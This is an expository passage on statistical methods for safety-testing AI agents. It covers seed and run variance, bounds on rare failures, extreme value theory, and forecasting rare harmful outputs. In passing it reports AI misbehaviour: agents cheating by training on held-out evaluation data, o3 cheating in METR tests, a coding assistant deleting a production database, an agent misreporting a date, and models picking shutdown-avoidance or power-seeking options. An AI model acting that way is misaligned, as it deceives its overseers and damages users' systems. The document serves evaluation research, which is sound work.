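Most of the older studies used small networks that learn games or simulated movement. Reinforcement learning is now also a standard stage in training language models, and seeds cause the same problems there. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about such training on one or a few GPUs, gives the number of seeds needed for each of two methods as

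n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² × 2σ² / Δ².

Here Δ is the true difference in score and σ is the standard deviation between seeds. For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84. Verma measured a σ of about 5 percentage points. With that σ, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, detecting 3 points takes 44, and detecting 2 points takes about 100. Few researchers train that many seeds, so a lot of small published gains may be due to chance.

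The figure of 5 points comes from one person's experiments, and σ can differ widely between set-ups. In one comparison, results from a model with weights compressed to 4 bits varied about a third as much between seeds as those from the uncompressed version. Since n depends on σ², the number of seeds required fell from 56 to about 7. Verma had concluded from a single seed that compression did not reduce quality, but later retracted that claim.

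These budgets are for comparing averages. Even 100 clean seeds would only bound the share of catastrophic seeds at 3%.

A confidence interval from a few seeds can be narrow by chance. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) introduces a safety benchmark with simulations fast enough to make 20 seeds practical on all eight of its tasks. It reports 95% confidence intervals for rewards and for a measure of safety-constraint violations. On average, the interval extended 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, however, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to agree more closely than the full set. A researcher could not have detected this from the three-seed interval alone. Three file agents that all looked equally safe could be misleading in the same way.

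The direction of an effect can also change between seeds. Mendi and Bent trained the language model Qwen3-8B to decide when to speak in a group conversation, then tested whether its written reasoning influenced its decisions. They compared how often the decision changed when they cut the reasoning off halfway and when they replaced it with neutral filler. A positive effect meant that the decision changed less often with half the reasoning than with filler. Three seeds of the same training method gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant on its own (p ≤ 0.020).

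Each p-value describes one trained model, so there is no contradiction. The test items could show how a particular model behaved, but not that the training method causes that behaviour. A second method, which also rewarded the model for depending on its reasoning, gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Someone who trained one seed of each method could have concluded that the extra reward had a large, small or negative effect, depending on the pair of seeds. Mendi and Bent therefore argue that researchers comparing training methods should use the training run, not the test item, as the unit of analysis.

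### When only the released model matters

Customers will use only the model that the developer releases. If the developer chose that model's weights before the test and tested those exact weights, the 0.30% bound on its failure probability holds however badly other seeds would have turned out.

The bound doesn't hold if the company uses the same test to choose the seed. Training ten seeds, running each agent 1,000 times and releasing one that had no catastrophes is the same mistake as repeating a test until it comes out clean. Clary and colleagues list standard corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the ten agents, which raises the bound for an agent with no catastrophes from 0.30% to 0.53%. The company could instead run the chosen agent another 1,000 times and compute the bound from the new runs alone.

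Clary and colleagues point out that choosing the agent with the highest score favours agents with variable results, since they are more likely to produce a very high score by chance. Such an agent may also have more very bad runs than a steadier one with a slightly lower score.

The reply also fails when the company retrains. If 5% of seeds are catastrophic and the company releases a newly trained agent every month, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the year's twelve releases is catastrophic, so each release needs its own test. The reply fails for any claim about a method too, such as a claim that a new kind of safety training prevents deletions. Verma accepts single-seed results for some measurements, such as processing speed, where variation within one run limits the possible error, but one seed can't support a claim that a method is stable across runs.

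Other seeds can also provide evidence about the released model. Suppose earlier training runs suggest that one seed in ten produces an agent that deletes data in 0.1% of runs, while the rest almost never do. After 1,000 clean runs, there is still a 4% chance that the released agent is one that deletes data at the 0.1% rate. If the one-in-ten estimate comes from only ten seeds, the true share of bad seeds could be as high as 39%, which would raise the 4% chance to 19%. A company that had trained only one seed would not have this evidence.

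Very few developers can afford to train a large language model from scratch ten times. A cheaper option is to repeat only the final reinforcement learning stage with several seeds, all starting from the same weights. This would show only how much chance in the final stage matters, because every copy would share the results of the earlier stages.

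## How agent evaluations report variation between runs

A trained agent's score varies from one test run to the next, even when the agent itself doesn't change. Several studies from 2026 measured this variation. Most of them looked at ordinary task success, so they show how stable an average score is, and only indirectly what a test might miss.

### Ten rounds of one benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported fault in real software and automated tests check the fix. They paired each of three models with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. They ran each pair at the temperature recommended for the model and again at temperature 0. Each of the 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

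Most papers report the share of tasks solved in a single round, meaning one attempt at every task. In this study, a configuration's best and worst rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for instance, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% with one scaffold at its recommended temperature. If a new agent beats an old one by 2 or 3 points after one round each, luck is a plausible explanation. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) report in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* that single rounds are also typical in research on how well models call software tools. When they repeated one such benchmark with ten seeds, scores on its longer conversations varied by up to about 3%.

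Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the coding results steadier. Qwen3-32B still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% with the same scaffold, and none of the six pairs of model and scaffold varied less than before. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. Testers who lower the temperature to reduce noise may therefore get no less noise and also test a different agent from the one customers will use.

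Two runs of the same task usually diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, the median first difference came at the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a change to the web framework Django and then worded its next step differently. In one run, the model searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the other, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

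Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many rounds a comparison needs using the formula that Verma applied to training seeds, replacing the standard deviation between seeds with the one between rounds. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 rounds per agent, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36. Both figures apply only to comparisons on the same 500 tasks. DeepSWE-preview's score of 31.4% varied by only 1.0 point between rounds, but the choice of tasks adds a standard error of about 1.8 points to any claim about similar tasks in general, and more rounds don't reduce that error.

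### Steady totals, unsteady tasks

A benchmark's overall score can barely change between runs even when individual results change a lot. When Podivilov and colleagues ran a coding agent five times on 32 test cases, half the cases had mixed results, but the agent's overall quality index averaged 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 0.9. The file agent's completion rate could be just as steady from test to test while the scenarios the agent mishandles keep changing.

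A few of the 15 cases that the agent passed in all five runs may well also have results that vary between runs. By the zero-failure formula, five successes in five runs give a 95% upper bound of 45% on a case's failure probability. An agent with a 20% chance of failing a case on each run still has a 33% chance of passing all five.

In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents long office tasks across several business applications and awarded partial credit for each correct result. They reset the software to the same state before every run. On an expense-claim task, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in three runs. On a task about a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.00, 0.21 and 0.68. A third model scored 0.10 on the expense claim all three times, which the researchers took as a sign of a deterministic failure. Three matching runs are weak evidence of this, because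 a model that scores something other than 0.10 in up to 63% of runs could plausibly produce them.

*WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) tested whether automated feedback helps a coding agent repair failed web-development tasks. The agent received feedback only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts with and without feedback were repeats of the same experiment. Even at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed on one first attempt and failed on the other. For a second model, 104 of 820 did. Based on the logs, the differences seemed to come from servers that started slowly, commands that timed out and file listings that came back in a different order.

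The number of independent changes was smaller, because the benchmark skips the rest of a project once an agent has failed a task twice. In one project, seven tasks changed in the same direction, probably after a single early divergence. If a safety test skips tasks in this way, testers should not count them as clean runs.

### Fifty-two identical runs

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied a single task in much more depth. The agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the researchers scored the result on flights the agent never saw. They ran six pairings of an agent program and a model, 52 times each.

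Scores varied more between runs of the same pairing of agent program and model than between the averages of different pairings. The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107 on a 0-to-1 scale, while the six averages spanned only 0.0095. When the researchers compared two pairings with the same model using three runs of each, the weaker pairing scored higher in 28% to 44% of possible draws. They estimated that a reliable comparison of the agent programs with the widest gap would take 39 runs of each program on one model and 113 on another.

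Agents broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, in only 10 of the 312 runs, but those 10 included the seven highest scores. A company that keeps the highest-scoring run without checking how the agent achieved its score is therefore likely to keep one in which the agent cheated. In a safety test, a high score is a reason to inspect the run.

The number of violations per pairing ranged from 0 to 5 in 52 runs. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 5.6% for a pairing with no violations and 19% for the one with five. Fifty-two runs per pairing, far more than most evaluations make, are still too few to tell which of these two breaks the rules more often. If both had the same underlying rate, all five violations would occur in the same pairing about 6% of the time. A gap of this size is even less surprising because these are the extremes of six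 pairings.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two statistics summarise repeated attempts at the same task. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Suppose testers run a task m times and see c successes. Their estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. Each estimate describes k runs drawn at random from the m that testers made, and the benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks. For a task solved in 6 of 10 runs, pass@2 is 87% and pass^2 is 33%.

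With the second scaffold, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass^5 would be about 0.5%. The real figure is higher because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

pass^k is closer than an average to what a cautious company wants to know, but as normally defined it treats an unfinished task and a deleted database alike. The file agent's testers could define success as "no production data deleted". All ten runs of all 100 scenarios then count as successes, and the estimate of pass^k is 100% for every k up to 10. For larger k there is no estimate, because no scenario has more than ten runs to draw from.

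An estimate of 100% still needs a lower bound, as does any result with no observed failures. If the testers treat each scenario's ten runs as one trial, they have 100 successful trials, so with 95% confidence pass^10 is at least 97.0% for new scenarios written in the same way. This bound holds no matter how similar the repeated runs of a scenario are, as long as the scenarios are independent.

Even a true pass^10 of 99% would be a poor result for this purpose. An agent that deletes production data in one run out of 1,000, regardless of the scenario, has a pass^10 of 99.0%, and it would cause about 1,000 deletions over the planned million tasks. With a k of 5 or 10, pass^k measures how likely an agent is to succeed on every one of a few attempts at the same task. The company wants to know about failures across a million different tasks, and estimating those from pass^k requires an assumption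 about how failures are spread across scenarios.

Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k the optimistic figure and pass^k the pessimistic one. When testers measure a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a network, the labels are reversed because an attacker who can retry needs only one success.

### Separating frequency from severity

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from average success. They ran 14 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench whose answers an earlier study had verified. They also reworded instructions, deliberately made tools fail and changed data formats. They used the results to calculate twelve metrics of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

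Over 18 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, and barely at all on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways to do a task.

Their measure of whether outcomes repeat is coarser than it looks. For each task it is

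1 − s² / [p̂(1 − p̂)],

where p̂ is the share of successful runs and s² is their sample variance. With five yes-or-no results, the fraction always equals 5/4 when the results are mixed, and the researchers' version of the formula makes it 0 when they all agree. Four successes in five therefore score the same as two in five, and the metric in effect counts the tasks on which all five runs agreed.

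The researchers report the frequency and severity of violations separately, which is an improvement on a single safety score, but either figure can mislead on its own. Their severity score is 1 minus the average severity of the violations that occurred, as rated by a language model. Suppose an agent commits ten violations in 100 runs, eight of low severity (0.25) and two of high severity (1). Its severity score is 0.6. If the developer eliminates all eight mild violations, the agent is clearly safer, but its severity score drops to 0. Reporting the number of violations at each severity level, along with the number of runs, would avoid this problem.

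High-severity violations were rare in all the frontier models on the customer-service tasks. Each model had 130 runs, five for each of 26 tasks. A model with no such violations in those runs could still commit them in 2.3% of runs if the runs were independent, or in 10.9% if each task either always or never led to one. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that metrics like theirs could have given early warning of incidents such as the one in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database. Whether they would have depends on how often the agent would have deleted a database. If it did so once in 1,000 independent runs, a test of 130 runs had a 12% chance of including a deletion.

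### How safety tests are reported

Tests for dangerous capabilities usually involve far fewer runs than these studies, because each run can be long and expensive. In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, was the first to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI also plots the best and worst runs at each level of token use and gives the number of runs behind each model's line.

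With that information, readers can calculate bounds on the success rates of other models that failed. Claude Opus 4.6 did not complete the attack in ten runs, so its success rate could be as high as 26%. The older Opus 4.5 had only five runs at the full token budget, so its rate could be as high as 45%. The lower bound for Mythos Preview is 8.7%, which is below the upper bound for Opus 4.6, so complete attacks alone don't prove that Mythos Preview was better. Its higher average number of steps is further evidence that it was. The band between best and worst runs can only widen as testers add runs, so a model with ten runs will tend to look more erratic than an equally variable model with five.

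Comparing small counts can mislead readers. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of 10 attempts, while an earlier version succeeded in three of 10. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least this large would still occur about 37% of the time, given nine successes in total. These 20 runs therefore don't show that the later version is better, although it may well be.

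Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model, reports an average success rate for one set of tests and pass@k, the share of challenges solved at least once in k attempts, for another. The average success rate on tests of complete attacks was 59%, up from 27% for an earlier model. On a set of smaller challenges, the model solved 20 of 22 at least once. This result means little without k, because a model that solves a challenge in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 96% chance in 30. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category. If a model failed all 10 attempts at a challenge, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate would be 26%, compared with 3.0% if it failed all 100.

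Some safety decisions follow the logic of a bound but don't report the numbers behind it. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. The company rightly assumes the danger until evidence excludes it. But it could be unable to rule out that level either because the model is strong or because the testing was limited. OpenAI cited strong performance in preliminary evaluations, and a published count of attempts and successes would let outsiders judge how strong it was.

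Results of tests for misbehaviour can be reported just as simply. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a finding by the evaluator METR that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks. From these counts, readers can compute a rate of 4.3% and, if the attempts are independent, an upper bound of 7.9%. Kaur's search through public reports on frontier models showed that such figures are less common than they should be.

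### Enough runs for an average, too few for a tail

Running as many rounds as Bjarnason and colleagues recommend would be a large improvement on current practice. But their recommendations are designed for comparing averages, and that many rounds would barely bound the probability of a rare disaster. The table uses their median variation between rounds and assumes that no catastrophe appears.

| Rounds of 500 tasks | Runs per agent | Smallest gain in average score reliably detected | 95% bound, independent runs | 95% bound, if each task always or never fails |
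|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 5.9 points | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 9 | 4,500 | 2 points | 0.067% | 0.60% |
| 36 | 18,000 | 1 point | 0.017% | 0.60% |
| 6,000 | 3 million | 0.08 points | 0.0001% | 0.60% |

Nine rounds are enough to detect a gain of 2 points. They would also be compatible with about 670 disasters in a million tasks like those in the test if the runs are independent, and about 6,000 if the danger lies in particular tasks. Further rounds help only in the first case, and testers need new tasks in the second.

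A rare failure also barely changes the average score. If an agent starts deleting data in 0.1% of runs, and each deletion turns a success into a failure, its score falls by at most 0.1 points. Detecting that drop from the scores alone would take about 3,500 rounds per agent, or nearly 1.8 million runs. Counting deletions separately takes far fewer runs, since about 3,000 independent runs without a deletion bring the upper bound on the deletion rate down to 0.1%.

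For readers to compute a bound themselves, a report has to state:

- What counted as a failure, when the testers fixed that definition, and how they checked each outcome. In one run, Shi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 had reported a bill dated 20 March when the accounting software still showed 19 March, so the agent's own account is not enough.
- How many scenarios there were, how many times the agent ran each, and how many failures each produced. Ten failures in one scenario and one failure in each of ten scenarios have the same total but support different bounds.
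- How many runs crashed, timed out or never reached the dangerous step, and whether the testers counted them.
- Exactly which agent they tested, including the model version, scaffold, prompt, temperature and token limit. The coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other, and Liu and colleagues changed scores by 6% to 8% just by laying out the conversation history differently.
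- Whether the testers fixed the number of runs in advance, and whether the published figure covers all of those runs or only the best ones.

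## Extrapolating the tail with extreme value statistics

Testers who can't do millions of runs can try to learn about very large losses from the moderately large ones they have already seen. Hydrologists do something similar when they estimate a 100-year flood from 40 years of river levels. For the file agent, testers would use extreme value statistics and the 20 or so worst losses to estimate the loss to expect once in 50,000 runs or once in a million. The distribution-free limits can't provide this estimate because they assume nothing about how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger.

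### Two theorems about extremes

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes the largest of many outcomes. Let M be the maximum of m independent outcomes from one distribution. M tends to grow with m, so the theorem subtracts a number b and divides by a number a, both of which depend on m. If the rescaled maximum settles into a limiting distribution that isn't just a single value, a and b can be chosen so that the limit has the form

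P((M − b)/a ≤ y) → exp(−(1 + ξy)^(−1/ξ)).

This is the generalized extreme value distribution, and its shape parameter ξ is the only information the limit keeps about the original distribution. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a limit exists. *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* (2015) states that the maximum must take this form if it converges.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem describes every outcome above a high threshold u, under the same condition. As u approaches the upper end of the distribution, the excess of an outcome Y over u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

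P(Y − u > x, given Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

σ sets the scale of the excesses. *Extremes and regular variation* (2020) credits Pickands with showing in 1975 that each limit exists if and only if the other does. The shape parameter is the same in both. The threshold version suits a simulation test better because it uses all the large losses rather than only the maximum from each block of runs.

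The sign of ξ determines what kind of tail the agent has:

- If ξ is negative, losses have a ceiling at u + σ/|ξ|.
- If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential. Each additional σ of loss makes the loss about 2.7 times rarer, and there is no ceiling.
- If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law. At ξ = 0.3, doubling an already enormous loss makes it only about ten times rarer. At ξ = 1 or more, the average loss is infinite.

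Both results hold only in the limit, and real data may be far from it. For normally distributed outcomes, the limiting ξ is 0. But Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, point out that convergence is so slow that the fitted ξ is negative for all practical purposes. A negative ξ implies a maximum possible outcome, so a tester who took the fit literally would report a maximum that a normal distribution doesn't have.

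### Peaks over threshold, step by step

The usual procedure, called peaks over threshold, starts with choosing a threshold u. A low threshold includes ordinary outcomes that carry little information about the tail, while a high one leaves too few outcomes to fit. *Intensity-Based Estimation of Extreme Value Models for Highly Censored Data* (2026) still describes the choice as an open problem. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways to choose a threshold, and consider about 20 exceedances the minimum for any fit. When they applied the procedures to summer rainfall in Padova, three gave thresholds of 13.6, 25 and 47.6 millimetres, which left 663, 271 and 54 days to fit, respectively.

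The next step is to estimate σ and ξ from the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed excesses most probable. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use a simpler method that needs only the mean excess A and the variance V of the excesses:

ξ = (V − A²) / (2V)

σ = A(V + A²) / (2V).

This method works only if ξ is below 1/2, because otherwise the true variance is infinite.

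Testers then check the fit. Above a suitable threshold, the average excess should change linearly with the threshold, with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), and estimates of ξ from higher thresholds should agree. A quantile plot compares the observed losses with those the fitted distribution predicts. Belzile and Davison warn that plots of ξ against the threshold are hard to read because the estimates share most of their data, and that a stable ξ doesn't guarantee a good fit.

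The last step is the extrapolation. Let ζ be the share of runs that exceed u. A run then loses more than u + x with probability ζ(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to 1/m and solving for x gives the return level, the loss that the agent should exceed once in m runs on average:

u + (σ/ξ)[(mζ)^ξ − 1].

When ξ is 0, this becomes u + σ ln(mζ). *Wireless Channel Modeling Based on Extreme Value Theory for Ultra-Reliable Communications* (2020) derives the return level in the same way for radio links that must almost never fail. Over m independent runs, the agent has about a 63% chance of exceeding the return level at least once, so the return level is not a worst case.

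The theorems also assume independent runs, but the file agent's runs come in groups of ten per scenario. If its 20 largest losses all came from four scenarios, the testers have closer to four independent observations of the tail than 20. Early users of the method kept only the largest value in each cluster. The testers could likewise keep only the worst run of each scenario, but that would leave only 100 values from which to choose a threshold.

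### The file agent's largest losses

Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 runs lost more than 100 megabytes, that the runs are independent, and that the fitted σ is 600 megabytes. The testers want the loss that the agent should exceed once in 50,000 runs, so mζ is 50,000 × 0.02 = 1,000. That loss is 3.7σ above the threshold if ξ is −0.2, 6.9σ if ξ is 0, and 23.1σ if ξ is 0.3.

| Shape ξ | Once in 1,000 runs | Once in 50,000 runs | Once in 1,000,000 runs | Ceiling |
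|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.5 GB | 2.3 GB | 2.7 GB | 3.1 GB |
| 0 | 1.9 GB | 4.2 GB | 6.0 GB | none |
| 0.3 | 3.0 GB | 14 GB | 37 GB | none |

Any of these shapes could plausibly have produced a worst observed loss of 2 gigabytes. Their estimates differ by a factor of two at the edge of the data, but by a factor of 14 at the scale of the deployment.

Twenty exceedances are too few to separate them. For large samples, the standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of exceedances. With k = 20 and ξ near 0, it is about 0.22, so a rough 95% interval runs from −0.44 to 0.44. At the top of that interval, the once-in-a-million loss is about 105 gigabytes. The testers would need 400 exceedances, or 20,000 runs with the same threshold, to reduce the standard error to 0.05. Even then, an estimate of 0 would be compatible with a once-in-a-million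 loss anywhere from about 4 to 10 gigabytes.

A single run can change the estimate considerably. If the 20 excesses have a mean and standard deviation of 600 megabytes, the method based on the mean and variance gives ξ = 0 and a once-in-a-million loss of 6 gigabytes. If the worst run had lost 4 gigabytes instead of 2, with the other 19 unchanged, ξ would be 0.2 and the once-in-a-million loss would be 17 gigabytes.

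The uncertainty is worse when the company estimates the probability of a particular disaster. Suppose again that it could survive any loss up to 50 gigabytes. A larger loss is impossible if ξ is −0.2, and has a probability below 1 in 10^37 per run if ξ is 0. The probability rises to about 1 in 2.6 million if ξ is 0.3, and to about 1 in 190,000 if ξ is 0.44, which would mean about five such losses during the deployment.

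### How the method errs on small samples

Small samples tend to make the tail look safer than it is. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, simulated samples of 1,800 observations, fitted generalized Pareto tails to the largest 20, 40 or 60, and estimated the typical maximum of 9,000 observations. The estimates of ξ and of the maximum were too low on average, although they extrapolated to only five times the sample size. The file agent's deployment requires extrapolating to 1,000 times the sample size.

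The choice of confidence interval mattered too. With the common method of taking an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, the true value exceeded a nominal 95% upper limit around 30% of the time. Profile likelihood intervals, which can be asymmetric, did better, but their upper limits could still fall below the true value at more than twice the intended rate. A further correction worked very well with 60 exceedances, but with 20 it made the intervals almost twice as wide and tended to be overcautious.

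The upper limit of a distribution is especially hard to estimate. The same paper fitted generalized Pareto tails to the ages of Italians who had lived to at least 105. With a threshold of 106.5 years, more than 900 people remained in the data, and the estimated limit to human life was 138 years. The 95% interval ran from 125 to 300 years, and the corrected method raised the upper end to 597 years.

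A poor extrapolation can be wrong by far more than these intervals suggest. In December 1999, about 911 millimetres of rain fell in three days on the Venezuelan coast, and the landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people. Belzile and Davison recall that a model fitted to the annual maxima up to 1998 implied a return period of about 18 million years for such an event. More sophisticated models of the same rainfall gave much more reasonable estimates.

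### Forecasting rare behaviour from elicitation probabilities

A harmful answer from a language model is usually a yes-or-no event, so it has no severity to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a query produces a harmful answer. Two queries may both have produced only harmless answers, even though one has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a harmful one and the other a 1 in a billion chance. The researchers measure this probability for each query in a small test and forecast the highest probability among the many more queries that users will send.

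They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. They assume that the largest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, the ξ = 0 case of the first theorem. The share of queries with a score above ψ then falls exponentially, so its logarithm is a straight line for large ψ:

log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

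Let ψₙ be the score that one query in n exceeds. The left side is then −log n, which gives

ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper's printed formula has a minus sign in front of b, which contradicts the line above it. Converting back to probabilities gives a power law, in which −log p is proportional to n^(1/a) and therefore shrinks as n grows. The researchers find a and b by fitting a least-squares line to the ten highest scores in the test.

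Suppose the highest elicitation probability, p, is 0.001 among 100 queries and 0.01 among 1,000. This tenfold increase in queries divides −log p by 1.5, from 6.9 to 4.6, and the line implies that each further tenfold increase will do the same. At 100,000 queries, −log p is 4.6/1.5² = 2.05, so the predicted highest probability is about 0.13. A query that produces the behaviour in about one in eight answers would be a serious problem, even though no query in the test produced it in more than 1% of answers.

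The researchers use the fitted line to forecast the worst-query risk (the highest elicitation probability), the aggregate risk (the chance of at least one failure), and the behaviour frequency (the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5). For the aggregate risk, they draw elicitation probabilities at random, taking ordinary values from the test and the most extreme ones from the line.

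#### Results for misuse

For the misuse experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Estimating the chance of a harmful answer by sampling would have taken a lot of compute, so in most experiments the researchers calculated the probability that the model being tested would write one particular harmful sentence, or a key word in it. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk for up to 90,000 queries and the aggregate risk for up to 500,000. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to a log-normal model of −log p.

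| Misuse forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

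The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal model. A rate of 34% is good for a best guess, which should be too low about half the time, but a 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time. A developer therefore can't use the forecast as a bound without adding a margin, and the method provides no uncertainty estimate for calculating that margin.

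A smaller experiment, closer to what users would experience, sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Using the highest probability seen in the test as the forecast was off by a factor of about three.

#### Results for misaligned choices

The second set of experiments used no adversarial queries. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to an assistant) for ordinary fields such as sales and medicine. With each prompt, the model answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that it picked the misaligned option.

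The line's forecasts of the highest probability for each question were wrong by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal model, and were too low in 24% of cases. The error rose to 0.14 on questions where no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 0.5. Developers most need forecasts for these questions, because the model has not yet favoured the misaligned option. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions, by averaging or other methods, the line's average error was 0.07, slightly worse than the log-normal model's 0.06. However, the line's forecasts were too low in only 22% of cases, compared with 80% for the log-normal model.

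The weakest step in the argument is the choice of the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues motivate it by analogy with the scaling laws of language model training, in which the logarithm of a model's error falls linearly with the logarithm of computing effort. The analogy makes the straight line plausible but doesn't prove it. Choosing the Gumbel distribution fixes ξ at 0 on the score scale, which removes by assumption the largest source of uncertainty in the file agent's table. The results support that assumption for queries from a single generator and for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test. The researchers didn't test larger extrapolations, or deployments whose queries differ in kind from those in the test.

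The file agent's testers couldn't apply the method to their record, because with ten clean runs per scenario, all 100 estimated elicitation probabilities are 0, and the score of 0 is minus infinity. Measuring probabilities near 0.001 would take perhaps 10,000 runs per scenario, or a million in total, as many as the whole deployment. The testers could reduce this number by dropping scenarios that are clearly not among the ten most dangerous. Calculating the probability that the model writes a particular deletion command at a particular point would take less computation, but it would miss every other way of deleting the data.

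### Forecasting unseen queries without a fitted tail

Angell and colleagues make a similar forecast without assuming a shape for the tail. Let F(τ) be the share of queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ. If n new queries come independently from the same population, the chance that at least one of them has a probability above τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

The researchers replaced F with the share observed in a test. They used 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests, estimated the risk of each by importance sampling, and assigned 30% to the test and 70% to a simulated deployment. The predictions closely matched the simulated deployment at a range of thresholds.

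This experiment was easier than a real deployment. The researchers took 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests and split them at random between the test and the deployment. Every request almost certainly had at least one paraphrase in the test, so the deployment contained new wordings but no new requests.

The formula also can't extrapolate beyond the most dangerous query in the test. When τ is above that query's elicitation probability, the observed F is exactly 1 and the predicted risk is 0, however large the deployment. When τ is just below it, one of about 2,300 test queries exceeds τ, and the predicted risk for a deployment of 5,400 queries jumps to 90%. Jones and colleagues' line avoids that jump, but only by assuming a shape for the tail beyond the data.

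### Training an agent against a fitted tail

Developers can also use a generalized Pareto tail to train an agent to avoid rare losses. A common objective is to minimise CVaR, the average loss in the worst cases. If those cases are the worst 0.1%, then 99.9% of the simulated outcomes contribute almost nothing to the estimate. A fitted tail brings in the moderately bad outcomes too. For the worst share w of cases, it gives

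CVaR = u + (σ/(1 − ξ)) × [1 + ((ζ/w)^ξ − 1)/ξ],

provided that ξ is below 1 and w is smaller than ζ. For the worst 0.1% of the file agent's runs, the formula gives 1.7, 2.5 or 5.1 gigabytes for a ξ of −0.2, 0 or 0.3. Without an assumption about the tail, the 95% limit was the full 10,000 gigabytes that the agent can reach. The runs are the same in both calculations, so the entire difference comes from the assumption.

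Pérez Mendoza and Godin built this formula into the training of neural networks that hedge a financial option by buying and selling the underlying asset to offset what the option might cost. In the simulated market, occasional price jumps made the option very expensive for its seller. One network minimised CVaR estimated directly from the worst 0.1% of losses, and the other minimised the fitted version.

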